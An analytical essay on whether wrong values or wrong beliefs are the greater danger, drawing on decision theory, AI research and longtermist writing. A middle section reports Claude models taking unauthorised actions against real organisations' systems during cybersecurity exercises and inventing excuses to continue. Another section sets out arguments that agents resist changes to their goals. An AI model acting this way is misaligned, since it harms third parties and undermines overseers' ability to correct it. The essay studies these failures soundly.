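Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of his behaviour, which any explanation has to include. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong his biases are and when they operate. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

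Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from one with the opposite values. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and replace the true planner with one that reverses the sign again before acting, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. A governor who is fairly good at protecting the province therefore looks the same as one who is trying to ruin it but whose mistakes lead him to take the same actions.

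These results depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The mirror-image result does not depend on that conjecture.

Yet people judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". These cover what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For instance, an auditor who assumes that few officials want a famine for its own sake will take a bad grain policy as a sign of ignorance or indifference. A small set of such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest,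 but people do not all start from the same ones. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has the unlikely pair. These motives are opposite, but her beliefs about Bob's cards differ too, so she makes the same call. Examining her brain might show which explanation is right, but only if the observer already knew which brain states represented the cards and which represented Bob's mood.

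### Supplying the evidence

Letting Alice see Bob's cards is a simpler way to find out what she wants. If she sees that she will win and calls, she probably wants the money. If she folds, she probably wants Bob to win.

The same test, whether proof of the facts changes what someone does, works on many people who do harm. Proof that digital workers suffer would stop one of the two societies that created them but not the other. Similarly, a callous governor might count a famine as a loss of 4 and giving up the grain as a loss of 9, whoever is in office. If a messenger proves that the harvest has failed, the callous governor still keeps the grain, while the misinformed governor sends it.

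However, the test doesn't detect every value error. The departing governor also sends the grain once he has proof, because a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 4. Partial evidence doesn't distinguish him from the misinformed governor either. A report that is three times as likely if the harvest has failed raises the misinformed governor's credence from 0.1 to 0.25 and the departing governor's from 0.5 to 0.75. Each is then indifferent between sending the grain and keeping it, and any stronger report would lead both to send it.

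A person who carries on after seeing proof has probably made a value error, but a person who stops may have made one too. This matters when the harm is permanent, because proof may arrive too late. A governor with the right values would act once his credence in a famine passed 0.25, but the departing governor waits until his passes 0.75. An observer could detect his error by finding out independently how likely he thought a famine was, but not from his choices alone.

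Supplying evidence can also change incentives. If the messenger who tells the callous governor about the harvest also reports to the king, the governor may send the grain to save his career. In a fair test, he would learn about the harvest without others learning anything more about him.

Some people avoid the test by making sure the evidence never reaches them. A governor who closes the roads to inspectors gives some sign of his values, since someone who cared about the province would usually want easily available information that might change his decision. But he might sincerely think the inspectors are corrupt.

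Others accept the evidence and find a new excuse. Told that the harvest has failed, a governor may refuse to send food, claiming that the villagers have hidden stores. When a search finds none, he may claim that bandits would steal the shipment. Further evidence could correct each claim, so no single test shows what he wants. But if he replaces every refuted claim with another that supports the same decision, he is probably forming beliefs to support the decision, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The observer still has to rule out the possibility that he is honest but began so certain of one view that ordinary evidence barely moves him.

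### AI models that acted on real systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has applied a version of this test to its own systems. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

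Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to the models' false beliefs. The models had often written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted this as what they believed. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

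Its researchers edited the evidence the models saw and re-ran them from chosen points in the records. One point came just before Claude Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. When the researchers added signs that the system was real, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took unauthorised action stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those re-runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

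Other results suggest that the model could have recognised that the systems were real. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. It also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

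The model gave new excuses when questioned. In some re-runs it admitted a small chance of real harm, and the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or did less. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked to justify going ahead.

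A false belief explains more of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. The model recognised that it had reached a real company but reasoned as if the company were part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in 69% of re-runs without the evidence and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The relevant false belief was about permission, and an observer who tested only the model's belief about whether the company was real would have wrongly concluded that evidence had no effect on the model.

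An internal research model fell in between. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

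Anthropic still judged the conduct misaligned, meaning that the models' dispositions differed from those it had intended. It cited "biased reasoning", because the models read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and "recklessness", because they kept pursuing a task that might harm someone.

Recklessness would be a fault even if the models' stated beliefs were sincere. An agent that puts the chance of harming a real organisation at 5% should go ahead only if that harm would be less than twenty times as bad as failing the exercise. Failing an exercise does very little harm, so going ahead at 5%, or even at 1%, is hard to defend. Like the departing governor, Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was conclusive but gave too little weight to a harm that was merely possible.

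The case for a value error is incomplete, however. Anthropic points out that many of its training tasks really are simulations, which may have biased the models towards assuming that they are in one. The researchers also found an effect that looks more like a failure of will. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when given immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier. The re-runs started from records that already contained the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

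The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or had tried to hide what they did. The incidents are therefore little evidence of a system secretly pursuing its own aims, and better evidence of one that gives too much weight to finishing its task.

### Steady errors and erratic errors

Researchers can also study errors by giving a model the same task many times and looking at how its mistakes vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this method to ask whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split error into two parts:

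error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each response is scored by its squared distance from the correct one, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. A model that always answers wrongly has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that is right half the time has an average error of 1, half of it bias and half variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

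Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, collecting at least 30 responses to each question. Later systems have overtaken all of these models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems marked by automatic tests, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety.

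Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. This could be because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short responses to the same question. The longer responses were still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this latter trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

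Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They equate failures dominated by bias with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". But a consistent false belief also produces bias. Many of their tasks have factual answers, and a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times most likely has a false belief about chemistry.

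A governor who trusts inflated harvest figures every year withholds the grain in every famine, so his error is all bias even though he wants the right things. A governor whose sympathy for the province varies with his mood sends the grain in some famines and not in others, so part of his error is variance even though his values are at fault. The share of a system's error that is bias is therefore not evidence of whether its values are good or bad.

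Hägele and colleagues do split bias further, into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. This doesn't separate values from beliefs either, because a model with a false belief about chemistry will also fall short of its training objective. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM makes a related complaint, arguing that the paper and its publicity shift between a technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one.

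The split between bias and variance does matter for irreversible mistakes, whether wrong values or wrong beliefs cause them. Averaging several responses reduces variance. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of responses averaged, while bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is rarely practical for actions in the world, because nobody can reset the world and try again. An agent that chooses a disastrous, irreversible act 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred independent occasions.

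Repeating a task shows whether an error is consistent, but not whether it comes from wrong beliefs or wrong values. To find that out, a researcher has to change the evidence. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer thirty times, the researcher can supply the missing fact and run the task another thirty times.

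## The argument that wrong values are the greater danger

Much of the case for fearing wrong values more than wrong beliefs is based on the idea that agents tend to correct false beliefs but keep bad values. The rest concerns how much of the future's value depends on moral questions and whether better-informed people would agree about them.

### Agents correct their beliefs and defend their goals

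Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to get its facts right, but very few goals give it a reason to adopt a different goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both the protection of goals and the pursuit of knowledge. Together they suggest this argument:

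1. Accurate beliefs help an agent achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to correct false ones.
2. An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. By that standard the change will usually look bad, so the agent has a reason to resist it.
3. Becoming more intelligent does not guarantee that an agent will have better goals.
4. More capable agents will therefore tend to lose their belief errors and keep their value errors.

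Decision theorists can quantify the first premise. The value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. In the standard models this is never negative. The misinformed governor puts the chance of a failed harvest at 0.1 when the evidence warrants 0.5. By his own figures, keeping the grain has an expected loss of 3.6. If an inspector could tell him whether the harvest had failed before he decided, he would send grain only when it had, and his expected loss would be 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An inspection is therefore worth 2.7 to him, even though he doesn't know his estimate is wrong.

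The departing governor has the facts right but hardly cares what happens after the king recalls him. If a tutor could make him care about the province as much as he should, he would send the grain. By his present values, sending it has an expected loss of 5 and keeping it 2, so he would accept an additional expected loss of up to 3 to keep the tutor away.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants only paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The AI has to compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the goal it already has would almost always lead to more.

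The third premise draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday and would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man could be a brilliant planner even if that preference is irrational. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a superb planner might lack whatever it takes to understand them.

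But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible. The minds that people actually build or raise might still tend to have better values as they become more intelligent.

The second premise has exceptions. If others can read an agent's goals, it may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that they will trust it enough to make deals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and reveals it to deter attackers. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument for goal preservation and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. An agent that foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges them by its current goals, will protect those goals. An agent that judges each future by the goals it would have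 at the time could rate its future very highly by switching to a goal that is trivially easy to achieve.

People fit the premise less well than a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom observes that they often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what their values are. Someone who is not now fond of children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. A person who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has a reason to reconsider all her other values.

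The second premise is also less convincing for an agent with several goals, such as a person or a parliament, than for one with a single fixed goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying alive may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The paper is about self-preservation, but defending a goal could have the same drawback if it requires the agent to give up too much of what else it wants.

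The main objection is to the first premise, and MacAskill accepts part of it even though he worries about moral error. He grants that people may have too little incentive to be accurate, and that a false belief can even be useful, as when a shared religion helps strangers trust one another. Bostrom adds that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and that an agent with good advisers may need little of its own. His example of an animal that stops needing to think is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

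The incentive to learn the truth also applies only to facts that could change what the agent does. The callous governor would keep his grain even if he had proof of a famine, so he has no reason to order an inspection. Likewise, a society that does not care about its digital workers has no reason of its own to find out whether they suffer.

Someone defending the argument can reply that a weak incentive to correct an error is still better than an incentive to protect it. The incentive to be accurate also grows with the stakes, so the most powerful agents would have the strongest reasons to get their facts right. Bostrom thinks an agent that might become the first superintelligence, and shape the future as it liked, would place a very high value on improving its own thinking. This reply is weaker for irreversible acts, because an agent that cares about the truth can still do permanent damage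 before it finds its mistake.

### As control grows, accidents shrink

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, argues that terminal preferences, meaning what agents want for its own sake, are the best guide to future harm. If civilisation survives long enough, it will probably invent technologies such as superintelligent AI and advanced spaceflight, and reach "technological maturity", with tremendous control over the physical world. It could then prevent most of the harm that nobody wants. Deaths from starvation and infectious disease have already fallen dramatically since 1800. Powerful agents would have chosen most of the harm that remained, so it would depend on their values. Althaus and colleagues accept that natural and accidental harms still dominate, and say only that intentional harm will "plausibly" overtake them.

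There is also evidence that some people want terrible things. In a survey of 1,084 people, some respondents said that people should create hell if it does not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Nobody can act on such a wish today, but a ruler with advanced AI might be able to, and an AI that faithfully did what its owner wanted would then make things worse.

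Answering a survey question about hell has no consequences, and far fewer people might be willing to order such suffering. A more general problem is that belief errors can also cause intentional harm. A ruler who kills a minority because he believes invented stories about a plot intends every death, but he might have spared them if he had known the truth. Fanatics, as the essay defines them, are absolutely certain about facts as well as morals, so their danger comes partly from belief errors. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some fanatics would keep their values even after ideal reflection. The argument needs this to be true of enough powerful people, which is very hard to test.

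Technological maturity would not end belief errors either. A civilisation could build digital workers to any specification and still be wrong about whether they feel anything. Forethought warns that evolutionary forces could also determine the long-term future without anyone choosing it, even if nearly everyone had the same moral view.

The most serious objection is that humanity may never reach maturity. Until it does, accidents are the main danger by the essay's own account, and a single accident could be final. A society with excellent values could be destroyed because it wrongly thought an engineered virus was harmless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* thinks it "wildly too optimistic" to treat survival as nearly assured, and argues that estimates putting the chance of disaster below 10% do not hold up once you look closely at the problem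 of aligning superhuman AI.

Forethought's *Better Futures* gives illustrative numbers that could support a reply. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

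Flawed futures can be a bigger problem than extinction even if survival is unlikely. Let *S* be the chance of survival and *F* the share of the best feasible value that a surviving future achieves. Removing the threats to survival adds (1 − *S*) × *F*, and perfecting the surviving futures adds *S* × (1 − *F*). The first gain is larger only when *S* is smaller than *F*. If *F* is 10%, the chance of survival would have to be below 10% for extinction to be the bigger problem.

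This comparison measures the size of each problem, not how easily anyone could solve it. It also compares extinction with a disappointing future, which is not the same as comparing wrong beliefs with wrong values, because a doomsday cult could cause extinction on purpose and a surviving society could waste its future through a factual mistake. The result also depends heavily on the low figure for *F*, which needs its own defence.

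### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought argues that a rich, free and peaceful society could still miss most of what was possible, because the value of a future may be the product of many factors:

V = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Each factor measures, from 0 to 1, how well the society does on one issue, such as its treatment of digital beings, the size of its population or the variety of its lives. A society that scores 0.8 on ten factors has a value of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A society that scores 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth has a value of 0.1, so one bad failure does about as much harm as ten modest shortfalls.

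Forethought's toy model draws each factor at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future with n factors is 1/2ⁿ, so it halves with every factor added. With five factors, it is about 0.03, and more than half of all futures have a value below 0.01. A future better than 75% of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% has a value of about 0.48.

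This is an argument about wrong values only if most of the factors are moral questions and a society can get one badly wrong without noticing. Forethought lists many possible mistakes. A society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might fill the future with identical lives when variety matters, or use up its resources quickly because it wrongly cares less about later generations.

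Many moral views imply that a catastrophe is already happening, which gives this argument some support. People who think that everyone matters equally wherever they live can point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases, while opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year. These views cannot all be right about everything, but if even one of them is right about its catastrophe, most of the world is failing to recognise a grave wrong.

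Whether the factors multiply is less clear. They roughly do in a person's life, where severe depression can take away much of the value of good health, money and friendship. They also do for a total utilitarian, who multiplies the number of people by their average wellbeing. But if value were the average of ten factors, nine scores of 1 and one of 0.1 would give 0.91, so a single failure would hardly matter.

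Forethought also argues, without relying on the toy model, that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures count as mostly great by their standards. On a linear view, for example, value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to the best use. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

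Other views put an upper limit on value, so that one happy solar system might be enough to get more than halfway to the limit. Many of these views are fussy too. Suppose a view adds up good and bad things separately and treats them symmetrically. If one solar system of happiness gets more than halfway to the upper limit, one solar system of misery gets more than halfway to the lower limit. An almost perfect civilisation spread across 10²² stars could therefore lose more than half the possible value because a single solar system went wrong.

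A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is much more forgiving, but it has a strange consequence. A future in which vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancel out is only as good as extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

One objection to the product model is that some of its factors are matters of fact. Forethought's own list includes wrong views about whether we live in a simulation. Suppose three of five random factors are moral and two are factual. A society with perfect values and random beliefs would have an expected value of 1/4, and one with perfect beliefs and random values would have 1/8. If two factors were moral and three factual, these results would be reversed. Nobody knows the true numbers, which also depend on how one draws up the list. "The treatment of digital beings" could be one moral factor, or it could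 be split into a factual one about what they feel and a moral one about how much it matters.

The best reply is that science will push the factual scores towards 1 but may not change the moral scores. This repeats the argument from correction. The product model shows how much damage the remaining errors would do, whether they are errors of fact or of value, but it gives no independent reason to expect errors of value.

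The toy model also treats the factors as independent, but a society that thinks carefully about digital beings may well think carefully about population too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and the chance of reaching at least half the possible value would be about 13% instead of less than 0.1%. The truth is probably between these extremes, since a society could be right about some questions and wrong about others, as many past societies were.

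Another limitation is that the product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, but a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. Suppose the factor for how a society treats the beings it creates can fall to −0.5. If the society scores 0.5 on nine other factors, its future has a value of about −0.001. If it scores 0.9 on all nine, the value is about −0.19, because a large and efficient civilisation produces more suffering. This makes bad values look more dangerous, since good engineering would add to the damage. But a society could also score −0.5 because it sincerely believed that its suffering workers felt nothing.

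### Better information may not bring agreement

A narrow target would matter less if everyone ended up aiming at it. Future people will probably have superintelligent advisers, and one might expect those advisers to help them work out what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that for this to be enough, most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and be motivated by it, and that this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

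Proponents of this argument accept that many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI could help settle many such disputes and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. But people who no longer made any factual or logical mistakes could still disagree about what is good.

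Present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement because much of it concerns things that are useful for many purposes. People who care only about pleasure and people who care about satisfying preferences both want good health. If technology could produce exactly what each group wanted, their plans would diverge, and the second group might see little point in a future full of happiness machines. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they will end up far apart.

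If antirealism is true, there is no moral truth for people whose values differ to converge on. Reflection involves choices that neither facts nor logic can settle, which Forethought calls "free parameters". People have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, how to trade one good against another, and whether each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. Two people can make these choices differently without either being mistaken, so correcting their mistakes will not make them agree. If the target is narrow, even a small remaining difference could make each of them lose most of what they value.

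If realism is true, there is a correct view, and good arguments could move very different minds towards it. This makes agreement about what is right more likely than it would be under antirealism. But the correct view would probably seem strange to most people, and might be far from anything they now want. They might then avoid learning it, or accept it without changing how they act.

Many people would probably not ask whether their values are wrong. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Forethought also gives the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. Few people would decide against it because they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above anyone else's.

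Both halves of the argument can be questioned. Nobody knows what the moral truth is like, so the claim that it would seem alien is partly a guess. One form of realism holds that goodness is a property we perceive directly in good experiences, so anyone who had those experiences would be inclined to believe they were good. If antirealism is true, disagreement does little harm as long as people end up with views that are easily satisfied by the futures others prefer. The argument therefore depends on most moral views being fussy.

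In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments that went into *Convergence and Compromise* moved his estimate closer to 10%, and after studying them in more depth he settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are personal judgements, not calculated from a model. His estimate rose even though *Convergence and Compromise* argues that general agreement is unlikely. The essay presents deals between people who still disagree as more promising.

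### Moral trade and threats

People with different values can still get much of what they want by trading. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them while owning only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Moral trade works the same way, except that at least one side trades to make the world better. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

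Deals between groups with different moral views could save much of the future's value. If most people wanted an ordinary human utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Groups could also combine their aims, for instance by creating beings who are both blissful and wise.

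Trade could even stop some value errors from doing harm. Take the society that gets a benefit of 5 from its digital workers and gives their suffering a weight of only 4. If everyone knows that the workers suffer, the society gains just 1 by continuing to use them. A minority that gives the suffering its proper weight of 100 could pay the society 2 to stop, and each side would be better off by its own values.

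The minority needs to have its facts right, though. Suppose there is no proof, and the society has the correct credence of 0.5 that the workers suffer. It then expects to gain 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 by carrying on, so it will not stop for less than 3. If the minority has the right values but a credence of only 0.02, it will pay at most 0.02 × 100 = 2. The two groups cannot agree on a price, so the suffering continues because of the society's wrong values and the minority's wrong beliefs.

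Coordination could help even when nobody cares very much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of a thousand people can spend one coin on a private luxury worth 1 to them, or give it to a moral cause, where each coin is worth 0.01 to every one of them. Anyone deciding alone will buy the luxury. If all thousand agree to fund the cause, each gets 10 instead of 1.

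Advanced AI might make such agreements easier by enforcing contracts and finding deals that people would have missed. But the gains are smaller if both sides want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes, since there may be no deal that serves both much better than dividing the resources between them. Groups that seem similar can have the least to gain from trading with each other. If two people both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, neither has much to offer the other, and either might gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

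Trade also requires that people with the right values have something to trade. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. Even in a democracy, a majority could ban something it hardly cares about, even though a minority values it above everything else.

Threats are another danger, because bargaining power can come from the ability to do harm. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, Alice spends the resources on things he thinks are worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

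If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose a given quantity of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. Using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would then cancel all the good done with the other 99%. People with the right values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion without anyone carrying out a threat. Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. It still thinks people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

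## How a false belief leads to an irreversible act

The argument that agents correct their false beliefs assumes that they have time to do so. Suppose a society releases an engineered organism because it wrongly thinks the organism is harmless. Its scientists may find the mistake within a week, but by then nobody can recall the organism. A society with the right values and every incentive to be accurate can still do permanent harm if it acts before it discovers its mistake.

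### The value of waiting

Suppose an act gains 10 if a belief is true and loses 100 if it is false. A society that gives the belief a probability of 0.95 expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 by acting now, which is better than doing nothing. But suppose a test would show whether the belief is true, at a loss of 1. If the society tests first and acts only if the belief is true, it expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

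The test is worth paying for because the act is irreversible. If the society would soon notice a mistake and could undo the act for a total loss of 2, acting now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4, and testing first would waste money.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reasoning in 1974, as did Claude Henry in separate work. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists call the version that comes from learning "quasi-option value", and here it is 8.5 − 4.5 = 4. The prospect of better information therefore tends to count against acts that nobody can undo, which is called the irreversibility effect.

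The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the effect with a forest that could become farmland. In a version of its example, preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it holds valuable genetic material and 60 if it does not, while preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Preserving it for good is worth 190 on average, so clearing it at once is the better choice under a conventional analysis. But a government that waits to find out can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if not, which is worth the average of 320 and 140, or 230.

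The OECD notes that waiting has this advantage only if the government will learn something. Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But sometimes people can learn what an act does only by doing it, and then the best they can do is try it on a small scale. The advantage of waiting may also be modest in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified more conservation, but mattered less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right.

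A bigger difficulty is that the agent decides whether to test by using the same credence that may be wrong.

| Credence in the belief | Value of acting now | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −12 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.995 | 9.45 | 8.95 |

Overconfidence makes the act look better and also removes the apparent reason to check first. If the evidence warrants only 0.8 confidence, a society that acts now at 0.95 takes a gamble with an expected value of −12 while believing the value is 4.5. At 0.95 it would still choose to test first, and the test would save it. At 0.995 it would not, because it would expect to lose more by testing than it would gain.

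Scientists can test whether the organism will kill wild birds, but they cannot test a terminal value, such as how much the birds' deaths matter. Waiting may still help somewhat. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives an option value from uncertainty about future preferences, since people who keep a forest can still enjoy it if they come to care about it more. But a change in preferences does not show that the earlier ones were mistaken, whereas a decisive test would show which belief was false.

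Waiting therefore protects much better against belief errors than against value errors. Someone who fears wrong values more can cite this as support. One reply is that the protection works only for people who wait, and for many decisions nobody can make everyone wait.

### Five well-meaning actors

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose five laboratories could each release the organism, all of them want only the common good, and a release would be a disaster. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the organism safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

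1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41

With twenty laboratories it would be 88%. The group does badly because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though no laboratory is selfish or unusually careless. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

In the general model, each agent's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, four agents are enough for about a 50% chance that at least one acts.

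The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the paper's historical cases, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off an explosive chain reaction. He first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not take the information back. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he did wrong.

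They propose three ways for a group to avoid the problem:

- Its members can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is often slow, and it is risky if the information is itself the danger.
- Each can ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it too dangerous, since only then does their own decision matter. In one version of the model, an agent who knows that one other could act should require an estimate above 0.54 instead of above 0, and one of a group of four should require about 1.
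- Each can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go.

If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, at least three of them would have to be wrong for the release to be approved, and the chance of that is under 1%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

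One objection is that lone dissidents have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that unilateral action is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that they benefited from a push towards acting alone.

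The objection is weaker where a mistake would be permanent. If a group wrongly votes against publishing a document, someone can still publish it next year, but once one laboratory wrongly releases an organism, the others cannot put it back. A rule that delays some good acts may be worth having if it also prevents a few bad ones with permanent effects.

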